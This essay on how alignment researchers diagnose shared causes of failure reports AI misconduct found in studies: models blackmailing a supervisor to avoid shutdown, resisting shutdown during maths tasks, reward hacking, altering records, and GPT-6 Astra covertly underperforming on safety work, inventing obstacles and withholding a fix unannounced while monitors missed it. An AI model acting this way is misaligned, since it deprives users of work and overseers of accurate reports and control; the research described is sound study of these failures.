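Experimental evidence is mixed. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which scores answers as people would, and the language model may learn to exploit its errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports an attempt to fix this by adding about 15,000 pairs of answers to the 30,000 or so samples in the reward model's original training set. In each pair, one answer used a known exploit and the other was good. The added pairs did not remove the difficulty, because the language model exploited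 the new reward model too. Its scores from that reward model kept rising, while its results on a separate test, MindEval, first improved and then declined.

Different exploits can share a cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained on minor exploits went on to use new ones and sometimes behaved harmfully in unrelated ways. If bad behavior spreads like this, good behavior might too, although the finding does not show this.

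The AI company Anthropic has tested this with a failure close to the shutdown problem. In a simulated office, a model reads emails revealing that a supervisor is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so. The training method made a large difference. Anthropic found that training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced bad behaviour there but not on separate audits, so a developer who looked only at the original test would have thought the problem was solved.

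Training on ethical reasoning worked better than training on good behaviour alone, according to Anthropic figures reported in Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. Examples of good behaviour reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, while the same examples with ethical reasoning added reduced it to 3%. Training on 3 million tokens (pieces of text) in which the AI advises people facing ethical dilemmas worked as well as training on 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

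Other results are mixed. Anthropic trained a model first on material about how it should behave and then on simple conversations, and the good behaviour carried over to complicated tasks where it acted as an agent. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a similar stage of training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs. The effects tended to disappear after later reasoning training and did not extend to more realistic tests.

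Researchers can compare how often related failures occur in models with and without a patch to find out whether it has moved a difficulty. If these failures become more common, the patch has probably moved the difficulty. If they stay as common as before, it has fixed only the case it targets, as happened in Anthropic's audits. If they become rarer, it has probably reached a shared cause. Finding new failures isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities. After the blackmail had largely stopped, Anthropic described models that altered records, hid a code change or mislabelled a transcript in other simulated settings, but those tendencies may have been there all along.

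Some resistance to shutdown may not come from an incentive to survive. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. A clearer instruction should not have been enough to stop models that were searching for any way to stay active.

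## When repeated failure is misread

A designer who watched Grok 4 avoid shutdown might have blamed a drive to survive and spent months on the wrong repair. A mistake about a shared cause can last much longer, because people who wrongly believe that a whole class of schemes is hopeless may avoid it for decades.

### Causes that fit every failure

In the discussion of *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah points out that one objection is always available. Designers can't fully control what patterns of thought a training algorithm produces, or how those patterns will behave in new circumstances. He turns this into a failure story with blanks:

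1. Designers train a model M to do a task X with an algorithm A.
2. They fail to consider some circumstance C.
3. The model learns a rule of thumb H that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in C.
4. C happens.

The story fits a spam filter as well as a superintelligent AI, and schemes that work in practice as well as schemes that don't. Christiano replies that he starts from much the same story, but then has to explain what it is about H and C that leads to disaster. He fills in details and drops the story if they contradict each other. He can't fill in every detail, since that would mean specifying every number in the model, so he accepts the story as plausible after a limited number of steps. Christiano and Shah agree that this takes judgement, and Shah doubts that he could reproduce Christiano's.

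Failures aren't evidence for a cause so general that people could have named it whatever happened. Such a cause also doesn't help a designer decide what to change. "Simulating a person takes less computation than translating the predictor" is a better diagnosis because it could be false, and it implies that if it were false, a penalty on computation would work.

### Counting independent attempts

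We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much failures should change our minds. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an obstruction, and that without one each attempt would have a 10% chance of success. Twenty attempts are certain to fail if there is an obstruction, while the probability that all 20 fail without one is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. After 20 failures, the probability of an obstruction rises to 1/(1 + 0.12), or about 89%.

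This calculation treats the attempts as independent. If the 20 attempts are variations on three ideas, and variations on the same idea succeed or fail together, they count as only three attempts. Without an obstruction, the probability that all three ideas fail is 0.9³, or about 73%, so the probability of an obstruction is 1/(1 + 0.73), or about 58%.

| Independent failures | Probability of an obstruction if each attempt had a 10% chance | If each had a 1% chance |
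|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58% | 51% |
| 16 | 84% | 54% |
| 20 | 89% | 55% |
| 197 | Over 99.99% | 88% |

The last row shows the result of treating all 197 entries in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge as independent failures. But the entries converged, and most explored approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had already considered. ARC's write-up describes about 16 kinds of strategy. Counting each kind once gives an 84% probability that the problem is unsolvable, which is still too high because several kinds fail for the same reason. A 10% chance of success may also be too high for a few weeks' work on an open problem. At 1%, 16 failures raise the probability from 50% to only 54%. The contest is therefore weak evidence that the problem is unsolvable, though ARC learned a good deal from it about particular strategies.

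People who share a background may also share a blind spot. Suppose that, if a solution exists, there is a 30% chance that it lies outside anything they would think to try. Then even without an obstruction, there is at least a 30% chance that all their attempts fail. Starting from even odds, no number of failed attempts can raise the probability of an obstruction above 1/(1 + 0.3), or about 77%. Raising it further takes either an argument that covers untried schemes or attempts by people who think differently.

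### An algorithm found by failing to prove it impossible

Sometimes people prove that one class of schemes fails and assume that the result extends to a wider class. Lynch and her colleagues did this after extending Cremers and Hibbard's result about sharing a printer from two processes to n. They first required bounded waiting, a limit on how often other processes may overtake one that is waiting. They proved that the shared variable then needs at least n + 1 values, using a version of this argument:

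1. Process 1 starts printing. The others arrive one at a time, and each pauses once it is waiting.
2. Suppose that the variable has the same value after process 7 arrives as it had after process 4 arrived.
3. Processes 1 to 4 then can't tell that anybody else has come. They can keep taking turns among themselves as often as they like.
4. They overtake process 7 more often than the limit allows.

The team then tried a weaker kind of fairness, in which every process eventually gets a turn but there is no limit on overtaking. They proved that this takes at least n/2 values if processes remember nothing from earlier rounds, and they tried to raise the bound to n. It seemed very unlikely that n processes could share fairly without enough values to record that each one was there.

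The team never found the proof. The earlier argument fails here because process 7 must now wait forever, and in an endless run it has to take a step now and then, which may reveal its presence. By studying why each promising proof failed, the team learned what features a working algorithm would need, and an algorithm with those features worked. It uses about n/2 values for n processes, or about 50 for 100 processes, compared with at least 101 under bounded waiting.

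Lynch calls this a counterexample algorithm because it is too complicated to be practical but refutes the conjecture that no such algorithm exists. She estimates that her intuitions about whether a task is possible have been wrong about half the time, and she advises alternating between looking for a proof and looking for an algorithm. Looking for an algorithm can also help to prove impossibility, because the reason one algorithm fails sometimes turns out to apply to all of them.

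Commenters on *My research methodology* disagree about a similar extension in AI alignment. Some people argue that an AI will probably be dangerous because most goals, pursued hard enough, lead to catastrophe. One commenter answers that most possible bridge designs would also fall down, yet betting that new bridges will stand would reliably win money, because engineers don't pick designs at random. Another replies that this depends on someone being able to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can yet do the equivalent for AI. The first commenter is right that counting all possible designs doesn't show how the ones people choose will behave. The reply is also fair, because bridge builders have a record of success that alignment researchers lack.

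### A theorem about one definition

A theorem can be correct and still cover less than people want to know. Programmers would like to give out programs that others can run but not understand, for example to protect a secret inside the code. Scrambling code for this purpose is called obfuscation. In 2001, Boaz Barak and colleagues studied a natural definition of success, under which anything people can work out from the scrambled code they could also have worked out by running the program and looking at its outputs. They proved that no method achieves this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that contain the same long secret numbers, α and β:

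- C returns β if its input is α, and 0 otherwise.
- D takes the code of another program, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Anyone who has the code of both programs, however well scrambled, can give C's code to D and get 1. Someone who can only run the programs can't do this, and would have to guess α to find out that C ever returns anything except 0. The code therefore always reveals something that running the programs does not. Barak and colleagues then combined C and D into a single program with the same property.

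The theorem rules out obfuscation under one definition, using programs built to defeat that definition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that all obfuscation is impossible. The same paper proposed a weaker definition, indistinguishability obfuscation. It requires that if two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate method in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to build one from well-studied cryptographic assumptions. This weaker kind is enough for many of the uses people had in mind.

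ARC relied on the weaker kind in its contest. To defeat schemes that try to recognise a human simulator by inspecting its internals, it suggested that indistinguishability obfuscation could scramble the simulator so thoroughly that nobody could adapt it to another task. This slightly overstates the definition, which guarantees only that the scrambled simulator reveals no more than the scrambled version of any other program of the same size that gives the same answers. ARC added that simpler scrambling would be enough against the proposals it received.

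A theorem about alignment could leave a similar gap if it covered only reporters that must always answer. A reporter that raises an alarm in doubtful cases would be enough for the diamond's owner.

### Matrix multiplication

The usual way to multiply two n-by-n matrices (square grids of numbers) takes about n³ multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81, and by 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd had brought the exponent below 2.3755. More than three decades of further work lowered it only to 2.371177. *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (Li, 2026) traces all the improvements since 1990 to refinements of one technique, Strassen's laser method, applied to one family of starting calculations.

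The slow progress could have meant that the true exponent was close to 2.37 or that the technique was nearly exhausted. In 2015, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall gave a reason to suspect the technique by proving that a broad generalisation of it, applied to those starting calculations, could never get below 2.3078. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) described a new record as also the end of the line for the method. Many people hoped that the exponent would turn out to be 2, the lowest possible value, since the answer alone contains n² numbers. According to Quanta Magazine, opinions about this depended on a sense of how the world should be.

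In the methods Li describes, researchers choose a calculation that takes few multiplications, then look for large matrix products hidden inside many copies of it. One of Strassen's starting points was a list of q sums of the form x₀yᵢ + xᵢy₀. If arbitrarily close approximations are good enough, q + 1 multiplications produce the whole list. The sums look like the row (x₀, y₀) multiplied by a matrix with two rows, a product that would normally take 2q multiplications. If they really were such a product, choosing q = 3 would give an exponent below 2.322.

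They aren't, because the x's and y's swap roles in half the terms, which the method does not allow. Researchers knew this, and Li describes the later development of the laser method as a long struggle with the problem. Strassen got only 2.479 from this calculation.

In October 2026, OpenAI released proofs by an AI model that overcame the problem. The central idea, which Li calls the untwisting lemma, is that with enough copies, the swapped terms can replace a genuine matrix product. The argument researchers had rejected was invalid, but its exponent was attainable. Applying the lemma once to Strassen's old calculation gives 2.322, lower than every exponent found in the following decades. Starting from the multiplication of polynomials instead gives 9/4, or 2.25. Pass (2026) soon turned the result into an explicit algorithm in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*.

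The limit of 2.3078 was correct but did not apply to this proof. According to Li, existing limits of this kind cover methods that fix a starting calculation and then remove parts of it. The untwisting lemma first adds another calculation as a catalyst, which the proof uses and later cancels out. The rest of the lemma's proof relies on the laser method itself, so adding the catalyst was enough to put it outside the class of methods that those limits cover.

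Researchers proved several different limits on the exponent:

| Limit | What cannot get below it |
|---|---|
| 2.3078 | A broad generalisation of the laser method, applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd calculations |
| 2.16805 | Work on the same calculations with the untwisting lemma added |
| 2.25 | Any combination of the ingredients in the proof of 9/4 |
| 2.25 | Any arithmetic method whatever |

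The first three are limits of methods, and only the last is a limit of the problem itself. Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam (2026) proved the third in October, in *Multiplying matrices via polynomials*. They did not know whether 9/4 was the true exponent, but they gave a condition under which it would be. OpenAI settled the question in November with a partly computer-checked proof that no method can do better.

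The Russian news report *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) states that multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions and subtractions aren't counted. For n = 10,000, that is half a billion operations, although the answer has only 100 million entries. The proof uses a different task, checking several separate lists for repeated items. If matrix multiplication had a lower exponent, one could shrink the networks that do this checking below a size already known to be necessary. The computer-checked version of the proof covers methods that don't use division. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson was surprised less by the value 2.25 than by a proof of any exponent above 2.

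Anyone who took the slow progress as a sign that 2.37 was close to the lowest possible exponent was wrong. Those who blamed the method were right, but the November proof shows that any of them who also expected an exponent of 2 were mistaken. Nobody could have inferred the lowest exponent from the failures near 2.37, and finding it took both a better method and a proof that covered all methods.

### The dispute over worst-case reasoning

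Critics of the propose-and-refute loop think it encourages people to give up on schemes too early. Whenever somebody describes a possible danger, the designer treats it as real and moves on to schemes that would survive it. After several rounds, the designer is considering only a narrow range of contorted schemes and may have abandoned the most promising ones.

One critic's example is an agent that people reward for approaching a diamond. In the standard counterexample, the agent learns how people produce the rewards and starts to manipulate that process. A designer who accepts this story concludes that simple reward training can't work. The critic conjectures that a network already trained to predict and imitate won't model its own training in detail at first. Early rewards would then strengthen its concept of a diamond, and later training would build on that. The critic admits this may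 be wrong, but thinks experiments could narrow the uncertainty. A designer who has ruled out reward training has no reason to run those experiments.

A simple calculation supports the complaint. Suppose a designer has rejected five schemes, each because of a single danger that has an independent 50% chance of being real. The probability that all five would have failed is only 1 in 32. But the designer doesn't know which would have worked, and few people would risk much on a scheme with a 50% chance of disaster.

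Christiano drops a failure story once he finds it inconsistent. If a story violates an assumption about the world that he thinks alignment can rely on, he states the assumption and throws out every story that violates it. Dropping stories can restore schemes they had ruled out, but it doesn't always. With imitative generalization, he found that the original story was impossible but a more complicated version had the same difficulty.

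He also defends using models much simpler than real neural networks. He has not seen an alignment scheme that works because a model is complicated, so he doubts that a scheme that fails on simple models would succeed on complicated ones.

This answers only part of the criticism. The story about manipulated rewards is consistent, but so is the critic's more hopeful story, and looking for contradictions won't show which is true. Defenders of the loop reply that a designer may answer a counterexample with an experiment and return to schemes that earlier counterexamples seemed to rule out. But they are wary of relying on experiments with today's networks to predict the behavior of far more capable ones. Christiano sees perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work will matter, so he wants theoretical and empirical work to continue in parallel.

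A worst-case story is weak evidence about what will happen in practice, especially if people can tell such a story about almost any scheme, including good ones. Twenty consistent stories about twenty schemes might reflect a shared obstruction, or only the skill of the people who wrote them.

### When to stop working on an algorithm

Shah asked Christiano how he knows that a failure story is compelling enough to make him look for a different algorithm. Shah was thinking of iterated amplification, which people had raised hard cases against years before Christiano moved on from it. Christiano replied that his bar is low, since he treats a failure story as plausible until something proves it implausible. Iterated amplification had probably never met that standard. Even when Christiano was most optimistic about it, he could describe how it might fail by the time he had finished writing up an early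 version.

He kept working on the scheme because he thought it could change. When he discussed the translation example at a workshop in about 2016, he hoped the learning itself could take place inside the amplification process. Assistants would then divide up the work of learning a language like any other work. He now thinks the main problem with this is that learning produces intermediate results too large for the model to memorise and too complex to recompute when it needs them.

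By early 2018, he thought the approach needed new fundamental ingredients. He gives ordinary reasons for the delay: he had moved to applied work, he did not yet have a clear idea of what safety would require in the worst case, and too many parts of the scheme might have been broken for him to examine each one properly. Even later, he didn't think anyone had written a very clean argument that the approach can't work.

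Christiano took one plausible story of failure as enough to show that a scheme was unfinished, but not enough to abandon it. He gave more weight to problems with the repair he had hoped for. A designer can decide sooner whether to abandon a scheme by writing down, when a counterexample first appears, which repair is supposed to deal with it and what would show that the repair can't work.

### Checks on a diagnosis

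Before giving up on a class of schemes, designers can put the diagnosis through several checks:

1. Name a scheme, or a fact about the world, that would avoid the blamed cause. If nobody can think of one, the cause may be as empty as Shah's story with blanks.
2. Define the class exactly, then look for a small addition that would take a scheme outside it, as the catalyst did in matrix multiplication.
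3. Weaken the definition of success step by step, and find out whether the weakest version that would still be useful is also out of reach.
4. Count the separate ideas behind the failed attempts rather than the attempts themselves.
5. Spend some time trying to build what the diagnosis rules out, and study why the attempts to prove it impossible fall short.

The most informative check is to predict how a scheme that nobody has examined yet will fail. Suppose three independent failures have raised the probability of a shared cause to 58%. If the next scheme also fails, the probability rises only to 60%, because nine schemes in ten would fail even without a shared cause. But if the diagnosis implies which assumption will break, and only one scheme in ten would fail in that way without the shared cause, then seeing that failure raises the probability from 58% to 93%. If the scheme works, or fails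 for another reason, the diagnosis is wrong or covers fewer schemes than claimed.

ARC's account of resource penalties has passed a test of this kind. Before the contest, ARC had published its counterexample to penalising late results, and entrants who penalised the number of activations met a counterexample with the same structure. The test would have been stronger if someone outside ARC had looked for the second counterexample. The 2015 limit on the laser method also correctly predicted that later refinements would stay above 2.3078, but it did not cover a proof that used a catalyst.

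Designers should write down their predictions about a scheme before anybody examines it, and somebody else should choose the scheme. They should also test a scheme that avoids the blamed assumption but is otherwise as similar as possible to the ones that failed. If that scheme fails in the same way, the assumption was not the cause.

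## What AI models can contribute

A designer can now ask an AI model to attack a scheme or test a diagnosis. The model might help find counterexamples, simplify them, group them by cause, state the assumption that each group contradicts, and prove that every scheme with that assumption fails. The evidence that models can help is most direct for finding counterexamples and writing proofs, because in mathematics and programming a computer can check both. It is harder to check whether two failures have the same cause, so the evidence on grouping and explaining counterexamples is less direct.

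### Finding counterexamples

In early 2025, models were bad at finding counterexamples. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to programming contests. A model received the contest problem and the faulty program, and had to write code that printed an input on which the program would fail. A script checked that the input obeyed the problem's rules and compared the program's output with a correct solution's. To keep the task hard, the benchmark included only programs that had passed many tests and that random inputs could not break within a minute.

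The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini, found inputs that made about 9% of the programs fail. Judging by its contest rating, it could have solved about 49% of the same problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution raised its score only from 8.6% to 9.3%, so lack of the right answer was not its main difficulty. The benchmark accepted any input that made the program fail, however long, so it did not test whether models could simplify counterexamples. Delta debugging can simplify program inputs without a language model.

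These scores are now out of date. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible, until an internal OpenAI model disproved this belief.

Another refutation concerns an assumed obstruction, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It holds that, in the worst case, the time needed to solve the kind of problem that SAT solvers work on must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Researchers had assumed it when arguing that many other problems have no fast algorithm. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written disproof, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes alongside other recent results. The disproof does not show that all those problems are easy, but it removes one reason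 to think that searching for faster algorithms is hopeless.

A designer can't infer from such successes how often a model would find a flaw in a given scheme. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, but the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Those problems also had exact statements, which few alignment schemes have.

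### Proving that a class fails

AI models can also prove results about whole classes. For example, a model wrote the proof that no arithmetic method can multiply matrices with an exponent below 9/4. People increasingly check such proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

This practice has spread quickly. In May 2026, a new AI counterexample discussed in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* had no Lean version. By August, OpenAI's model produced a Lean certificate for each result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The much larger October release had Lean versions of about 42% of its main results, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of those manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised another 14.

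Some proofs are now too long for people to check. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked with Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean ran the proof through its checker and had "full confidence" in it.

The checker can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Programmers have written the checker's core in several languages, so people can guard against such bugs by running a proof through more than one implementation.

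For alignment, a bigger danger is that the computer checks a different statement from the one people care about. Anders Hansen and colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the accompanying paper in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. People could judge whether it does because mathematicians had already agreed on what counts as a solution.

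Eliciting latent knowledge has no agreed definition, and the proof checker Lean would accept a proof based on a useless definition. So designers who leave the proof to a computer still have to read the definitions and check, for example, that the defined class includes the schemes they had in mind.

### Automated researchers and ten failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether models can repair alignment failures. The study, from Anthropic and its fellows programme, covered ten:

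- sycophancy, or giving in to a user's mistaken belief
- deception
- hallucination
- concealing uncertainty
- complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training
- prompt injection, or obeying instructions hidden in the data a model is processing
- power seeking
- reward hacking
- social bias
- violating privacy

For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, and used it to train a small model for about 30 minutes. It then received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks, shared them with the other agents, and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the small model's general abilities.

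The best methods closed between 26% (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score. Experienced researchers had also proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing the scores and the researchers could not.

Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark hidden for each failure, and the agents' top method improved on the untrained model in all ten cases. The methods they selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These methods reduced almost every failure in audits where another AI model held simulated conversations with the trained one.

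The results were much worse when agents had only one benchmark to improve. One team's best method against prompt injection closed 71% of the gap on the benchmark the team had worked on. On three tests the team had not used, the method closed 69% of the gap in one, closed 2% in another, and worsened the score in the third. Someone who ran only the most favourable of these tests would have concluded that the agents had found the cause.

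Three more teams each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark. Each improved its score on that benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not used was close to zero. An agent that has to pass only one test may well find a patch, so designers should judge a repair by unseen counterexamples that look different from the ones the agent has seen.

The agents' explanations are also informative. The best method against deception started from the observation that a small model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, but may answer differently if a user offers a tip for saying what the user wants to hear. The agent that developed the method concluded that missing knowledge was not the cause. It also warned that training the model to ignore all added text would make the model ignore legitimate instructions. The agent therefore wrote pairs of training examples that differed only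 in whether the statement they contained was true.

This resembles reducing a failure story to the one detail that matters. About 55% of the 1,601 proposals in the study used matched pairs of some kind. The method closed 82% of the gap, which is some evidence for the agent's diagnosis. But it combined six kinds of training example, so we can't tell from the score how much the matched pairs contributed.

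Chen and colleagues chose failures that people can already measure. They left out harder problems, such as eliciting latent knowledge, where people may not notice that a repair has failed.

### One change, several failures

If one change reduced several failures that seemed unrelated, they might share a cause. Most of the runs could not show this, because each team's benchmarks covered only one failure. Chen and colleagues also ran a version in which agents had to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, from a somewhat different list that included encouraging self-harm and harassment. They used models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and 116 of 340 submissions reduced all ten behaviours on the smaller model, compared with 141 of 227 on the larger one.

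This is weaker evidence for a shared cause than it looks, because an agent can put ten separate remedies into one set of training data. A model can also do better on all ten measures by refusing more requests, even if the behaviours have different causes. Chen and colleagues rejected submissions that refused harmless requests measurably more often than the original model. This check accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections on the smaller model, including the highest-scoring submission, which beat the best accepted one on nine of the ten behaviours.

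In another run, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on them closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This small number of examples might have been enough because the failures have few causes. But the early version had already received some alignment training, so the examples may only have strengthened what it had learned.

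A more informative experiment would be to train a model against deception alone and measure the other nine failures, while checking that the model did not refuse more often. The researchers could then repeat this for each of the other failures. If training against deception reduced sycophancy and training against sycophancy reduced deception, but neither affected privacy violations, deception and sycophancy would be good candidates for a shared cause.

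### Many answers, few ideas

Twenty counterexamples from one model may all rest on the same idea. The agents in Anthropic's study repeated themselves in this way when they proposed repairs, and 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same basic approach. In one experiment on jailbreaks, Chen and colleagues gave each of five agents a different human idea and sorted their proposals into eight families. At first the proposals were about as varied as if the agents had used 3.7 families equally often, compared with 2.8 when all five started from the same idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 proposals, and in the second half of the runs the figure was about 1.3 however the agents had started.

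These agents could see which methods scored well and had good reason to copy them, so a model listing counterexamples may not converge as much. Still, a designer who treats its answers as independent failures could become far too confident that a whole class of schemes is hopeless. Chen and colleagues got more unusual methods by rejecting any proposal that another model did not rate as surprising enough. For counterexamples, a designer can ask the model to assume that the cause of the last failure is completely gone, then find a failure that would still occur. If it repeatedly fails to find one, either the earlier failures had the same cause or the model cannot generate a different one.

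A model may also group failures because their descriptions are similar, even if their causes differ. It might group the blackmail in Anthropic's simulated office with the mathematics test in which models avoided shutdown, because both can be described as an AI resisting being switched off. But clear instructions ended the resistance in the mathematics test, which suggests that those models had misunderstood what to do.

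To test a grouping, a designer can rewrite the stories with different names and settings, shuffle them, and ask the model to group them again in a new session. If a group changes, it probably depended on the wording. It could still be wrong even if it stays the same, so the designer should also fix the supposed cause and check whether every failure in the group disappears.

### Less effort on safety research

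A model may also do worse work when the subject is AI safety. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions or invented obstacles during safety research, without telling the user. OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks. According to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, the code in each pair did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented one task as safety research and the other as capabilities research.

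According to OpenAI's report, as quoted by the blog thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no gap. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had first noticed the problem.

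To find the cause, OpenAI removed groups of runs and measured the gap again:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| None | 6 percentage points |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs in which the model's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs in which that reasoning contained any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Ethical doubt therefore seems closely connected with the gap. This doesn't prove that doubt causes it, because doubts may arise most often in tasks Astra does badly for some other reason. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not identify the exact cause. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

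A model asked to break alignment schemes could provide a few weak counterexamples without mentioning a better one. A good counterexample often describes how an AI could evade its monitors, so a model might hesitate to share it. In one case, Astra withheld a fix for code in an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring, and did not tell the researcher that it had done so.

A model's failure to find a flaw is stronger evidence that a scheme is sound when the model finds a larger share of the flaws that exist. Suppose a scheme has a 50% chance of being flawed. If the model finds only 9% of flaws, as o3-mini did with programs, its failure to find one lowers that chance to 48%. If it finds 80%, the chance falls to 17%. But if reluctance reduced its success rate from 80% to 50%, the same proportional drop as Astra's from 16 to 10, the chance would fall only to 33%.

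Designers can estimate this rate by giving the model schemes with flaws they already know about. The flaws should be unpublished, since published ones may have been in the model's training data. Designers can also ask the same question with and without any mention of AI safety, or try a model from another developer. Telling the model to be careful may backfire, because that instruction made Astra's gap 50% larger.

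### A proposed way to question a model

The following procedure is a proposal, not an established method. It combines the search for a shared assumption with safeguards like those in Anthropic's study, where agents described their methods before seeing results and could not see the final test.

1. Describe the scheme in neutral terms and ask for the smallest case in which it fails. Remove each remaining detail in turn and check that the scheme then works.
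2. Ask which of the scheme's assumptions this case contradicts. In a new session, ask whether the scheme would still fail if each of them were true.
3. Ask for a new scheme that should fail if the diagnosis is right, and for the exact way in which it should fail. It should look as different from the original as possible.
4. Ask for a scheme that should survive. It should be as similar to the original as possible, but avoid the blamed assumption.
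5. Write down both predictions, then check them without relying on the model's own judgement. Depending on the schemes, this could mean an experiment, a computer search through a toy world, a proof in Lean, or a review by people who have not seen the diagnosis.

Suppose a vault has five cameras, a guard trusts whatever most of them show, and one hack makes all five show a diamond. The smallest case in which the guard's rule fails has one camera, a hack and no diamond. The rule works only if the cameras show something different when the diamond is gone.

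As a scheme that should fail, the model might suggest training a large neural network on a million past camera readings. As one that should survive, it might suggest adding a scale that the hack cannot affect and having the guard trust the scale.

The designer can check both the network and the scale by listing the four combinations of diamond or no diamond and hack or no hack. The network fails for the same reason as any scheme that uses only the readings of two cameras that the same hack can fool. The scale gives the right answer in all four cases. The diagnosis would have been wrong if the network had worked, and a failure of the scale would have meant that the vault had another problem.

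These four cases cannot show whether a thief could tamper with the scale in a real vault. The designer could ask the model for ways to tamper with it, but would also have to test the scale.
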